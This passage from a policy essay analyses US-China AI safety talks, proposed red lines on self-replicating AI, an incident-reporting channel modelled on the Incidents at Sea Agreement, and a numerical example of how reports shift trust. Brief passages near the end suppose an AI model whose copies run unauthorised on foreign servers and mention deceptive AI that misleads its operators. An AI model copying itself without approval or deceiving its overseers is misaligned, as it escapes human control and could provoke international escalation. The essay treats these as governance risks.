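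Some American arguments for the talks would increase that suspicion. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials argue that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may help persuade sceptics in Congress, but Chinese negotiators can read it too. The talks therefore raise a mild form of the problem Coe and Vaynman found with weapons inspections, where the information that reassures a rival can also help it compete.

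Americans who distrust China can point to the chip dispute. When Xi said that the two countries should not guard against each other, he was probably referring partly to export controls, which China says constrain its companies. If Beijing made safety cooperation conditional on access to chips, the United States would lose far more by agreeing than by accepting the red lines alone.

### Have they accepted only cheap limits?

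So far, the pattern fits the claim that states accept only limits that require little sacrifice. Each promise left both governments free to do almost everything they already planned, and they avoided or refused whatever might have changed the balance between them. Downs and colleagues warned that a record like this is weak evidence of how governments would treat a more demanding agreement.

It isn't strong proof, though, because there are few cases and other explanations are possible. The first AI talks under Trump took place less than three months ago, while the agreement on incidents at sea was signed four years after the United States first proposed discussions in 1968. The result also depends on who is in office, since Trump has long opposed guardrails and another president might accept limits that he would reject.

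The claim that states readily accept limits when they give up little fits the record less well. A ban on AI systems disposed to copy themselves without approval should take little away from either country, but neither has offered one. Governments may think they would give up more than the ban's supporters believe, especially as most drafts include self-improvement in the same sentence. They may object mainly to inspections, or their negotiators may not have reached the subject. Narrower wording could help if governments are worried about what they would give up, but it would make little difference if they object to inspections.

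### Empty promises or a useful start?

Critics can easily argue that the promises are empty. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military pledge will work. Berkowitz similarly notes that the governments haven't said which incidents would be serious enough to report through the incident channel or what each would have to tell the other. Without such rules, a government could stay silent about an escaped model and claim it had kept its promise.

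Lonergan accepts much of this but thinks arms control is the wrong standard. She writes that the dialogue and the channel won't restrain innovation or change the balance of power, so it is more useful to judge them as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, which can reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) likewise thought the September steps were important, though there was no major breakthrough, because the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

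A promise alone builds little confidence, because a government that intended to cheat would make the same promise to get its rival to hold back. A government's behavior after an incident is more informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington sees a 50 percent chance that China is cheating on a limit. It expects a compliant China to report a serious incident 80 percent of the time and a cheating one 20 percent of the time. If China reports an incident, Washington's estimate that it is cheating should fall to 20 percent. If American spies discover an incident that China concealed, the estimate should rise to 80 percent.

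This could change whether a state complies. In the earlier example of a limit that gives up little capability, a state that did not fear being caught complied only if it put the chance that its rival was cheating below 40 percent. One honest report would be enough to bring its estimate below that threshold. Reports would have less effect if a cheating government reported harmless incidents to look honest, so the two sides would need to agree on which incidents count as serious.

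For the same reason, the channel may matter more for the red lines than the pledge on military decisions does. If copies of an American model began running on servers in Shanghai, American officials could use the channel to say that nobody had ordered it and to help shut the copies down. That might prevent the mistake Xiao fears, in which a government treats an AI accident as a deliberate attack. The channel would be less useful for deceptive AI, since a model that misleads its own operators may never affect another country.

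The Incidents at Sea Agreement gave both navies rules of conduct and a way to complain, so an officer could say which rule a captain had broken. The AI channel has no such rules yet. Brookings proposes an ongoing dialogue, rather than a negotiation, in which each side would explain how it identifies, tests for and reduces a specific risk. The two sides could also promise to contact each other between meetings if something urgent happened. Informal understandings might follow. The dialogue could begin with unauthorised replication, since both countries could discuss how to detect and remove the copies without revealing how they train their best models.

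It is unclear how quickly any of this will happen. The September agreement called for another exchange on AI by November, but neither Xinhua's report from Shenzhen nor Bessent's reported remarks mention one. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expects that meeting to address unresolved tariff issues.
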